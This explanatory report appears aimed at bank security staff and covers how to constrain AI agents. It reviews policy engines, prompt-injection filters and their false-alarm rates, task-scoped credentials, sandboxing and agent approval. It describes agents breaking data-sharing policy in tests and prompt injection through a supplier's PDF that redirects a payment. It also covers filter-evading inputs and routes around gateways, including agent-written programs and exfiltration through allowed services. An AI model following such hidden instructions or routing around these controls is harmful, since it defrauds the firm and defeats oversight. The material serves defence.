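| Content matching | Visible text | Caught 122 of 304 violations, with 5 false alarms |
| Sentinel | The firm's records of people and documents | Caught 267 of 304 violations, with 5 false alarms |

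The first two methods changed what the agent did, so their results count violations in runs of the 60 risky cases. Wu and Gong tested the other two on completed runs of the model alone, which contained 304 violations, including 18 in cases meant to be safe.

Putting the policy in the prompt more than halved the number of violations, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke policy in 25% of risky runs and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%. The prompt could include a rule against sharing restricted documents, but it didn't identify which documents were restricted. Content matching also lacked necessary information. It checked for amounts of money and words such as "salary", so it missed violations that depended on who the recipient was or who was allowed to read a file.

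Wu and Gong's Sentinel keeps a map of a firm's people, documents, projects and groups, with labels that the agent doesn't receive. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel adds the action's effects to a temporary copy of the map and checks seven conditions. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user to clarify.

In one example, an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential quarterly report, and tries to email a summary of both to a partner called Tom. Sentinel has recorded both documents as sources for the session, so it adds a link from each one to Tom. The link from the partner document is acceptable, but the link from the quarterly report would send internal information outside the firm, so Sentinel blocks the email.

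Sentinel missed 37 violations. In ten of these cases it returned a request for clarification, which Wu and Gong counted as a miss because it didn't definitely stop the action. A person answering the request might have caught some of these violations, but the user who asked the agent to share the onboarding folder may not have known that the reference sheet was restricted.

Wu and Gong removed random entries from the map to test how much Sentinel depends on complete records. With the complete map, Sentinel caught every violation on the measure used in this experiment. With 90% of the entries, it caught 86.8% on average, and with half of them it caught 51.6%. It caught 40% when they kept all the entries but removed the labels marking them as internal or external.

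Wu and Gong conclude from these results that complete records matter more than elaborate checks. The conclusion is plausible, but they wrote both the cases and the conditions that Sentinel checks, and their map contained every fact the cases needed. They also tested only email and file sharing, and they prompted the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions. A bank therefore can't use the 95% violation rate for models alone to estimate how often its own agents would break policy.

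The bank's checks would also depend on its records. Its engine may check that a supplier is on the approved register. But if the finance department suspends the supplier in the morning and the register only updates overnight, the engine will still allow a payment that day. The bank should set a maximum age for each fact the engine checks and refuse the payment if a fact is older than that.

### Delay and extra work

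The available figures on delay come from the people who built the systems. AWS previewed its engine in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) and claimed that agents would stay within their limits "without slowing down", but it gave no number. Customers can measure part of the delay themselves, because the gateway reports how many milliseconds it spends evaluating temporal policies.

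Wu and Gong report that Sentinel takes less than a millisecond to check an action on a map of about 100 entries, while a language model takes roughly one to ten seconds to respond. Tallam reports that the core of a policy engine makes decisions in single-digit microseconds. Neither figure includes a network trip to a shared gateway or a lookup in another system. For the invoice agent, fetching a bill's status from the purchasing system could take longer than applying the rule.

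Wrongly refusing a tool call can create extra work as well as a delay, because someone has to finish the task or find out why the agent stopped. Wu and Gong's test of Sentinel doesn't measure this extra work, because it used completed runs.

In IBM's own tests, CUGA completed more tasks with its policies than without them. On 27 customer-service tasks for a health insurer, the success rate rose from 70–81%, depending on the model, to 96–100%. On 26 office tasks, it rose from 28.5–50% to 66.2–82.3%.

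The five policies IBM describes for the office tasks all advised the agent on how to answer questions or choose tools, so these gains don't show that security limits make agents more productive. In one task, the user wanted the usual number of applicants for a vacancy, but the agent gave the total, 2,913. A policy told it to divide by the 40 similar vacancies, which gives about 73. IBM credits each policy with fixing particular tasks in the test, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

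The policies also made CUGA use about 1.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens, depending on the model and the test. Tokens are the units of text by which suppliers usually charge for models. A payment limit at the gateway avoids most of this increase because it adds no instructions to the prompt, but an agent that keeps retrying a refused payment will still use tokens on each attempt.

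## Screening what the model reads and writes

Firms use content filters to check what rules on tool calls can't, such as whether a supplier's bill contains a hidden instruction or a reply reveals confidential prices. A filter can screen the user's request, the documents and tool results the agent retrieves, and the text the model writes. Most of what the invoice agent reads comes from outside the bank, so it mainly needs a filter on retrieved documents.

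The bank also has to decide what happens when a filter raises an alarm. It could drop the document, stop the task, ask a person to review it, or record the alarm and carry on.

### How a filter works

The simplest filters match patterns. An international bank account number has a set format and check digits, so a pattern matcher can find most of them in an outgoing email. Malicious instructions are harder to match because their wording varies. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a list of keywords and text patterns as a baseline for prompt-injection detectors. The list caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test. It raised no false alarms in that test, but it flagged 22.9% of a separate set of harmless prompts about security topics, because people who discuss attacks use many of the same words as attackers.

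A trained classifier is usually a small language model that has learned from examples labelled harmless or malicious. It gives each piece of text a score, often between 0 and 1, and flags any text that scores at or above a threshold. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 flags a bill that scores 0.7, but one with a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless bills. Some products offer a few named settings instead of a numeric threshold. In Amazon Bedrock, according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, administrators choose None, Low, Medium or High for each category of harm, and High blocks the most.

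A judging model can screen for attacks as well as apply a written policy. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two such models a user's request and one tool result, then asked whether the result was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the start of the answer, so a firm can set a threshold for a judging model too. A judging model can take the user's task into account, which most classifiers can't, but the firm has to run a larger model on everything the agent reads.

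### Rare attacks and false alarms

Three measures describe a filter's errors:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the filter catches.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of the filter's alarms that are real attacks.

Suppose the bank's agents make a million calls a day, 100 of which carry an attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls.

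| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All calls | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The filter catches 95 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is 95 ÷ 10,094, or 0.94%. If staff spent five minutes on each alarm, the bank would need more than 100 full-time reviewers.

In general,

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

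where π is the share of calls that carry an attack, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Harmless calls outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1 in this example, so F matters far more than R. Perfect recall would add only five real alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The attack share is an assumption, and a bank will rarely have a reliable figure for it. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) therefore recommends calculating precision for a range of plausible shares. If 1% of the bank's calls carried an attack, the same filter's precision would be 49%.

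Published tests usually contain a far higher share of attacks than that. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of programs that look for signs of attack in records of agents' tool calls. In the test sets that mixed harmless and bad samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. In the paper's own tests, one detector ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time. With attacks in 2% of sessions, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every real one. Shire and Kim similarly report that their best classifier's precision falls from 89.3% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand is.

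False alarms also add up within a task. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless tool results, and the bank stopped every task with a flagged result, the bank would stop about 18% of harmless tasks that had 20 tool results each, assuming the errors were independent.

### One threshold for every team

If the security office applied one filter with one threshold to every account, the filter's error rates would differ from team to team. Shire and Kim tested a simple classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, on harmless text from several fields. It flagged 0.4% of the computer code, 1.2% of the financial text and 25.2% of the legal text. Another classifier caught nearly all the attacks written in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those in software language. A threshold that suited the bank's accounts department might therefore block many of the legal department's documents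 and miss attacks on its coding agents.

Changing the threshold doesn't always reduce false alarms enough. Shire and Kim's best classifier wrongly flagged about 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. They found no threshold that brought this below 10% while keeping the overall detection score they required, because many of the harmless prompts scored above 0.9. They chose these prompts to be difficult, so ordinary traffic would produce fewer false alarms. But agents that help the bank's security staff read attack reports would handle a lot of similar text.

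Instructions in a document can trigger false alarms even when they are unrelated to security. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents, mostly because they contained instruction-like language, as technical manuals do. A hospital's treatment protocols could be flagged for the same reason.

Teams also differ in how many attacks they face and how much disruption a false alarm causes. *Evaluating Deception* gives the example of calling a customer back before a high-value transfer, which may be worth doing even with more false alarms than a firm would accept on routine calls. Checking only high-value decisions can also improve precision. Suppose 20,000 of the bank's million calls lead to payments, and 80 of the 100 attacks are among them. Screening only those calls would catch 76 attacks and raise about 199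 false alarms, a precision of 28%. Staff could review 275 alarms a day, but the other 20 attacks would go unscreened.

Teams can't loosen a central filter in Bedrock, so if the security office set it to High for everyone, the legal department's only remedy for false alarms would be to ask for an exception. The security office would do better to set a central minimum that every team can work with, and require stricter settings for agents that read outside documents or move money.

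### JPMorganChase's Fence

JPMorganChase builds filters for individual applications. In the bank's 2 April announcement, *Strengthening LLM guardrails with synthetic data generation*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) describe Fence, a framework that deals with prompt injection, off-topic requests and invented answers "at the individual use case level". Their July paper, *Fence* (2026), explains the method.

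Fence trains a small model to be the filter for one application. Examples of misuse are scarce, so Fence uses language models to write them. The people responsible for the application define what the filter should block, and its logs supply harmless queries. Fence then works in a cycle:

1. A generator writes unsafe queries that fit the definition, either from scratch or by altering harmless ones.
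2. A discriminator receives a real query and a synthetic one, picks the real one and gives its reasons. Its instructions are to ignore whether either query breaks the application's rules.
3. An optimizer uses these reasons to rewrite the generator's prompt, so that the next queries have fewer of the features that gave the synthetic ones away.
4. The cycle ends after a set number of rounds, or when the optimizer finds that further changes would bring little benefit.

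The design borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which two models improve by competing with each other. In Fence, only the generator's prompt changes. When Lakara and colleagues let the discriminator's prompt change as well, the discriminator began sorting queries into safe and harmful. This correctly told real queries from synthetic ones, because every real query was harmless and every synthetic one was harmful, but it no longer helped the generator write realistic queries.

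They tested Fence on two of the bank's internal applications. For a tool that searches financial reports, they trained a prompt-injection filter on 500 harmless queries from the logs and 500 synthetic attacks, half of them specific to the tool. For a chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product, they trained an off-topic filter on 250 harmless queries and 250 synthetic ones. Both filters used Gemma-3-1B, a small model from Google. The test sets contained only real queries that people had labelled, with 467 safe and 114 unsafe for the search tool and 154 safe and 46 unsafe for the chatbot.

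| Filter | Injection: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Off-topic: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained with Fence | 95% | 0.92 | 76% | 0.66 |
| Filter trained on synthetic data from a single pass | 92% | 0.86 | 73% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 78% | 0.73 | 72% | 0.45 |
| Gemma without this training | 80% | 0.45 | 77% | 0.44 |

Accuracy is the share of all queries that the filter classifies correctly. It can mislead when most queries are safe. A filter that always answered "safe" would be 77% accurate on the off-topic test, slightly better than Fence. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, so it penalises a filter that ignores one of them. On both tests, the untrained Gemma's scores match those of a filter that always answers "safe".

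Fence did much better than the untrained model, and repeatedly rewriting the generator's prompt helped. But the paper doesn't report recall or false-positive rates, and its prompt-injection scores could come from quite different filters. A filter that caught 92 of the 114 attacks and raised 7 false alarms would get the same rounded scores as one that caught 106 and raised 21. With a million calls a day, the first would raise about 15,000 false alarms and the second about 45,000. The off-topic scores, which are easier to interpret, imply that the filter caught only about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 acceptable ones.

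The April announcement claims that Fence surpasses "existing industry solutions" on internal benchmarks but gives no figures, and the July paper reports no tests of commercial filters. The paper's tests cover only users' queries, so they don't show how well Fence would find a hidden instruction in a supplier's bill.

Applications also need different definitions of misuse, which strengthens the case for tuning filters to each one. Lakara and colleagues point out that a bank may want to treat a request for computer code as an attack when it is sent to a customer chatbot. The same request is normal work for a coding agent.

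A filter from the Bank of New York raises the same difficulty. *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, by Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues, describes how the filter was trained to detect sensitive financial information in prompts and answers. Its examples of risky prompts include a request for the account number used for supplier payments. The invoice agent needs account numbers, so this filter could block its ordinary work. The paper reports a recall of 98% for the filter and much lower recall for filters from OpenAI and Microsoft. But this is the bank's own evaluation, language models wrote most of the dataset, and 58% of the dataset was risky text.

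A bank could therefore set the requirement centrally and let each team tune its own filter. The security office might require a filter on every agent that reads outside material, with a minimum recall and a maximum false-positive rate. The team would write the definition, supply harmless examples and propose a threshold. The security office would approve the threshold and keep the test examples to itself, because a team that controlled both could set the threshold so high that the filter rarely flagged anything. JPMorganChase hasn't described such a division, except to say that the application's stakeholders write the first definition.

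### Suppliers' figures and outside tests

AWS claims that Bedrock's safeguards "help block up to 88% of harmful multimodal content", which can include both text and images. The 88% is a maximum, and the announcement doesn't describe the test or the threshold. AWS gives no false-positive rate alongside the figure, and one is needed because a filter that blocked everything would also stop 100% of harmful content. The figure also doesn't show how often the filter would catch an instruction hidden in a bill, or whether a payment was authorised.

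The same 88% figure appears in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025), so readers can't use it to judge whether the product has improved since then. Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reports it as "up to 88% accuracy", which is a different measure because accuracy also depends on how much harmless content the filter lets through.

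In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on text from eight fields. They used language models to write unsafe examples that broke published rules, along with harmless examples on the same subjects. The finance examples covered topics such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering. Bedrock's filter caught 53% of the unsafe finance examples, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none, and the best filter, from IBM, caught 86%. In other fields, Bedrock's filter caught between 27% and 80% of unsafe examples.

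These results don't disprove AWS's claim, because Kang and colleagues tested only text, on an earlier version of the product. Microsoft's zero may mean that its filter doesn't look for financial crime, but a bank that relied on the filter for this would still have no protection. Some of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

*TRACE* (2026) compares 18 filter models and finds that some block a lot of safe content while others miss much of the unsafe content. One of the more balanced models still missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.1% of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models were among those that blocked too much, yet in Kang and colleagues' tests they missed at least 99% of the unsafe finance examples. A bank can't assume that a filter that blocks too much of one kind of text will block enough of another.

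Liu's study is closer to what the invoice agent needs, because it tests filters on the results of agents' tool calls. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to collect results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then inserted known attacks and tested 15 prompt-injection detectors, including the five below. The last two columns show the attacks each detector caught after Liu set its threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate.

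| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at default threshold | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

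In one banking task, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. A bank that dropped flagged results would have failed that task even though the message was harmless. On BIPIA, an older test that uses emails, tables and code, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks Liu tested it on. The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on text resembling agents' tool results, and it did best on both sets of agent tasks. The judging models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on these tasks. They were small models from 2024, and a current one might do better.

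A detector's rank for catching attacks on one test poorly predicted its rank on another. False-alarm rates were more consistent between the two sets of agent tasks, but the rates on ordinary prose didn't predict the rates on those tasks. The bank should therefore measure false alarms on its own agents' tool results before choosing a detector.

Measuring a filter's false-alarm rate would require a large sample. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on 1,533 harmless results from τ-bench, but with that sample size the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, or almost 2,000 false alarms in a million calls. Liu's tests also used simulated data and left out commercial filters offered over the internet.

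### When a filter misses an attack

Kang and colleagues tested 19 content filters and found that all of them remained vulnerable to inputs designed to evade them. The earlier example doesn't account for such inputs, yet five attacks a day still get through, and one false bank account number could be enough to lose a large payment. Staff who see about 105 false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss alarms without looking.

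Nor would better detection stop the subscription renewal, which involves no hidden instruction.

For these reasons, Liu recommends using a detector together with defences that don't depend on recognising an attack. The *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026), from the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), likewise combines technical controls with governance and human oversight. At the bank, the filter can block some malicious bills before they reach the invoice agent and alert security staff to them. If it misses a false account number, the gateway's check against the supplier register can still stop the payment.

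## Limiting credentials, systems and network access

The gateway's check against the supplier register works only if the invoice agent can't reach the payment system another way. The bank therefore has to limit the agent's credentials, the systems that accept them and the network addresses the agent can contact.

### Three ways to hold authority

An agent can act through its own service account, with an employee's credentials, or with authority that an employee has delegated to it.

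| Arrangement | Whom the payment system identifies | Who answers for a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| Own service account | The agent | The agent's named owner |
| Employee's credentials | The employee | The employee, though the log can't show who chose the payment |
| Delegated authority | The employee, the agent or both, depending on the design | Often unclear if the employee wasn't watching |

A service account suits the invoice agent because the agent does one job for the accounts department, regardless of who is working that day. But anyone who can send the agent work can use some of the account's permissions through it.

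People commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*. If a bank's accounts clerk did this with an agent that pays bills, the payment system would record her as the payer, and the agent could open every other system she can, including those unrelated to bills. The bank would also lose non-repudiation, the ability to prove who made a transaction so that they can't later deny it. The same problems arise when an agent runs on her computer under her user account.

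Clinton considers accountability clear when an employee is at the keyboard, because the employee answers for the agent's work as for anything else done with their credentials. But a log with only the employee's name can't show whether the employee or the agent chose the supplier's account number.

With delegated authority, the clerk keeps her password and lets the agent use part of her access. The usual method is OAuth 2.0, a standard under which she signs in and approves the agent's request, and an authorisation server then gives the agent a token. Clinton finds accountability least clear when an agent uses this authority in systems the person isn't watching. Suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay the week's bills and goes to a meeting, and the agent pays a false bill. She approved the task but didn't see the payment, the builder wrote the instructions, and the security office approved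 the access, so each could reasonably blame the others.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, offers a partial remedy. The token names the agent as the client and the employee as the subject. The target system must use both when it decides whether to allow access, and the audit log records both. The bank could then distinguish a payment the clerk made from one the agent made for her, but it would still have to decide in advance who is accountable for the agent's payments.

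### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and uses it on behalf of someone who doesn't. A fraudster who can't make payments from the bank can hide a new account number in a PDF bill for the invoice agent to read. If the agent follows the hidden instruction, the payment system receives an ordinary request from an account entitled to send it. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warns that compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs.

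The problem can also arise without an attack. A trainee who isn't allowed to see what the bank pays its suppliers might ask the invoice agent, whose account can read every purchase order. The purchasing system can prevent this by checking the trainee's permissions as well as the agent's, and allowing only what both are permitted to do.

That check wouldn't stop the fraudster if a clerk had asked the agent to pay the bill. The clerk and the agent are both allowed to pay suppliers, so a payment made on the hidden instruction would be within both their permissions. To stop the false payment, the bank has to limit the agent to paying that particular bill, using an account number that didn't come from the PDF.

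### A credential for one task

OpenAI's August 2026 guide describes credentials that cover one task. For the 4,200-euro bill, they would work like this.

1. A clerk asks the agent to process the bill, which creates a task. A token represents the task and can record its purpose and scope. The bank binds the token to the clerk and to the agent's runtime, the running software that will do the work.
2. Before paying, the agent's harness exchanges the task token for a narrower, short-lived credential that is valid only for making a payment in the payment system. If the task doesn't include payments, the bank can refuse the exchange before the agent contacts the payment system.
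3. The payment system checks who is acting, on whose behalf and within what limits.
4. When the task ends, the temporary permissions expire, and the bank reviews any lasting effects.

The agent would need a new grant to renew the document-signing subscription, because the task covered only the bill. The narrow credential also limits the damage from theft, since someone who copied it from a log could use it only briefly and couldn't use it to read personnel records.

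Because the bank issues these credentials, it could also count how many payment credentials each agent receives in a day. It would then notice the twelve 9,500-euro payments even if the builders' code started a new session for each one.

A payment may pass through several smaller programs inside the payment system, and a token could leak from any of them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging it inside the payment system for a transaction token, which can fix details such as the amount. A thief who stole the transaction token for the 4,200-euro payment couldn't use it to pay 9,900 euros. But a transaction token protects only the request that the payment system received, so it wouldn't help if the agent had asked for the wrong amount.

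Someone also has to translate "process this bill" into permissions. Kasselman and colleagues leave that step outside their draft and expect it to happen during planning, before the agent asks for access. If the model did the planning after reading the fraudster's PDF, it might request authority to pay the false account, and the resulting credential would pass the later checks. The bank can avoid this by having a separate program take the supplier, amount and account number from the bank's own records. This works for a single approved bill, but no such record exists for a vague task such as "sort out the problems with our suppliers", so the bank would have to grant broad permissions or keep stopping the agent for approval.

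People who are asked for approval too often start to click "allow" without reading the requests. NIST compares this to attacks that send a user login prompts until they accept one. Kasselman and colleagues add that a "yes" in the agent's own window isn't enough, since the agent's code controls that window. The authorisation server has to obtain the approval itself, for example through a notification on the clerk's phone. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for such notifications doesn't fit mid-task approvals well.

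### Standards for agent identity

Firms can already issue short-lived credentials that work only for a particular system. NIST points to OAuth 2.0 and to SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs verifiable identities. NIST, like Kasselman and colleagues, warns against static API keys, which are long-lived strings that work for anyone who has them and don't identify the user.

The standards written specifically for agents are less mature. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for OpenAI, AWS, Okta and three other technology companies, mostly explains how to combine existing standards. OpenAI's guide lists it as an individual draft, but by September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had adopted it and replaced it with a new version that is still a draft. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a way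 to apply the same model to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

NIST is further from giving firms a worked example. Its proposed demonstration project is still at the concept paper stage. The paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and says they will inform a draft project description.

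### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Firms can already buy products that give AI agents identities, although the standards are unfinished. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, part of the system that many firms use for staff logins, became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to HubSite 365's *Microsoft Entra* (2026). An administrator approves a blueprint, which is a template that sets the permissions and policies for a class of agents. Microsoft says every agent created from the blueprint inherits those settings.

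The agent's identity has no credentials of its own. Its blueprint obtains tokens on its behalf, once a user or administrator has consented. This leaves fewer secrets to protect, but anyone who controlled the blueprint's credentials could probably obtain tokens for all its agents. The bank therefore shouldn't let two teams share a blueprint if their agents need to stay separate.

When an agent works autonomously, it is the subject of the access token, so access policies target the agent. In the pattern Microsoft describes as the most common, the agent instead uses a signed-in employee's identity and permissions. Microsoft offers separate policy templates for the two patterns, so a bank that restricted only autonomous agents could miss those using employees' identities, the agents for which accountability is least clear.

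Entra Diff's *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an AI-written summary of a change in Microsoft's documentation, reports that agents can't ask users for consent interactively and that the blueprint must authorise delegated permissions in advance. If the summary is right, administrators can limit what employees delegate.

Entra checks its access policies when it issues or refreshes a token, and some systems can also respond to certain events between checks. The policies can deny the invoice agent a token, but they don't assess each payment, so the bank still needs its gateway.

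According to Entra Diff, the product also has a preview policy for abandoned agents. It warns the owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. But the bank would have to migrate agents that use Microsoft's older type of application account, and users need a licence for Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7.

### How Claude Cowork isolates an agent

A narrow credential can still leak if the agent can read it and send it somewhere. Clinton's rule at Anthropic is that the environment an agent runs in should never hold "a credential worth stealing". His July 2026 account of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows how the company applies the rule.

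A remote Cowork session runs in a temporary sandbox on servers that Anthropic manages. When the agent needs a file from the firm's document store, it calls a connector, a link to that system. The call goes to a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the real credential and passes the request on. Because the credential never enters the sandbox, a hidden instruction can't make the agent reveal it, though the instruction might still make the agent misuse the connector.

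All traffic leaving the sandbox also has to go through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure or bypass. The proxy allows connections only to approved destinations.

Before an employee can use a connector, an administrator must normally enable it for the organisation, and the employee must then authorise it for their own account. Administrators can also limit a connector to certain roles, and block individual actions, such as deleting documents, for everyone or for one role.

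Anthropic began changing the employee's part of this process in June 2026. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a beta feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, after which employees inherit access through their groups in the firm's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

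For each connection, the identity provider signs a short-lived statement that a particular user may reach a particular server through a particular program, as the Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Identity assertion* explains. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) declared the MCP extension for this stable in June. But the format of the signed statement comes from *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), which was still a working-group draft in May.

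Central authorisation lets administrators withdraw access in one place and stop employees from connecting personal accounts by mistake. It also means employees no longer decide which systems their agents connect to. On her first day, a clerk might have an agent that can reach several systems she never chose to connect, which makes it harder to hold her responsible for what the agent does in them.

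Cowork can act outside the sandbox, because working with local files, the browser or the screen requires a desktop app that reaches the employee's computer directly. Removing an action from a connector also doesn't stop an agent from getting the same result another way. Clinton warns that an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's browser or command-line tools. His account comes from the supplier, and he doesn't report any outside test of these barriers.

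A bank can build similar isolation for its own agents without buying a dedicated product. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner suggests ordinary firewall rules and network segmentation, which divides a network into separate zones. She also advises checking for open ports that would let the agent out. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix lets his agents communicate only with a specific target through specific ports. The invoice agent might need to reach only the gateway and the service that runs its language model.

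### Closing the routes around the gateway

These limits block routes that a policy engine can't. If the builders' code still contains an old payment password, the agent can't use it while the network blocks direct connections to the payment system. The bank should still cancel the password, since someone could use it from another computer. If the approved gateway is the only one on the agent's list of allowed destinations, the agent can't reach a second gateway that lacks a policy engine.

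An agent that can run commands could write a short program that contacts the payment system directly, even if its list of tools doesn't include payments. OpenAI warns that a command shell combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. Network limits help because they apply to all the sandbox's traffic, including connections from programs the agent has written.

But the gateway has to stay on the agent's list, so network limits can't stop the agent from requesting a payment to the fraudster's account or for the subscription renewal. Blocking those payments still depends on the checks on the payments themselves.

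Data can also leave through a permitted destination. Clinton's argument that a list of permitted destinations leaves an attacker nowhere to receive stolen data is too strong for services that many customers share. If the bank allowed connections to a file-sharing service, an attacker could open an account there, and a list of permitted domains would allow uploads to the attacker's folder as well as the bank's. Email has the same weakness, because one permitted mail server can deliver to almost anyone.

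According to OpenAI, an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the firm has a way to disclose that data, and firms should test such combinations. Requiring approval for each email would help, but the agent would already have read the data and might disclose it another way. The bank could make the proxy accept only uploads to its own file-sharing account. It could also split the work, so that the agent that reads confidential contracts has no outside connection and the agent that emails suppliers can't read contracts. The bank would then have to control messages between the agents to stop the first from passing a contract to the second.

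### What the security office can impose alone

The security office can apply some of these limits without the builders' help, while others require changes to the agent or the target system.

| Limit | Can the security office impose it alone? | Changes that others must make |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted network destinations | Yes, if it controls the network where the agent runs | None to the code, unless the agent uses a blocked route |
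| Cancelling old passwords and keys | Yes, if it administers the accounts | Builders must update agents that still use them |
| Enabling connectors and removing actions | Yes, in products with central controls such as Cowork | None |
| Rules for issuing tokens | Yes, for systems that use the firm's central login | Systems with separate passwords must join it |
| A separate account for the agent | Partly; it can create the account | Builders must make the agent use it |
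| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Partly; it can provide the proxy | Builders must send the agent's calls through it |
| Task-scoped credentials | No | The harness must exchange tokens, and the target system must check them |
| Checking the employee's and the agent's permissions together | No | The target system must recognise both |

If the bank supplied a shared sandbox with the proxy and token exchange already in place, teams wouldn't have to write those parts themselves. The security office could then block connections to sensitive systems from anywhere outside the sandbox.

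Target systems can be harder to change, especially old ones that accept only a password. For these, the bank can keep the password in a proxy and block every other connection to the system. The payment system would then identify only the proxy's account, so the proxy would have to check the agent's task and record which agent and employee were responsible for each payment. The proxy would also hold a password that could be used to pay anyone, so builders should have no access to it.

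## Approving an agent and reviewing its changes

The bank can't choose an agent's permissions, credentials or network routes until it knows what the agent will do. Builders therefore have to describe an agent before the security office lets it reach real systems, and again when the agent changes.

### From proposal to release

A bank could divide the work like this.

| Stage | What the builder submits | What the security office decides |
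|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Purpose, owner, and the data, systems and actions the agent needs | Whether to open a draft registry entry |
| Risk assessment | Sources of outside text and the worst plausible outcome | The agent's tier and the limits it needs |
| Testing | Results from ordinary cases and attacks | Whether the limits hold, using tests of its own |
| Approval | The exact model, prompt and tools for release | Whether to recommend the agent to the manager who accepts the risk |
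| Limited release | A small first group and a way to correct mistakes | What results would justify expansion |
| Expansion | Results so far and the extra authority requested | Whether to expand, wait or cut back |

OpenAI recommends that the registry entry record the agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Pilots need entries too. The invoice agent's owner might be the head of accounts, who answers for its payments. The developer who built it would be a poor choice because they can't decide how much money the accounts department should risk.

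The bank should also ask at this stage whether it needs an agent at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the US agency CISA and four other national agencies co-wrote, suggests considering alternatives, including dropping a low-value process. If most suppliers sent their bills in one electronic format, conventional software could pay them and leave only the irregular ones to the agent.

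Firms can buy software for the registry. In AWS's version, a publisher submits a record describing an agent or tool, and a curator approves or rejects it. A publisher whose record is rejected can revise it using the curator's feedback, according to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*. But the curator is often also the registry's administrator, who can turn on automatic approval. According to AWS, this setting marks every submitted record "Approved" without a review. AWS intends it for development environments. An auditor who sees "Approved" next to the invoice agent should check whether a person approved it.

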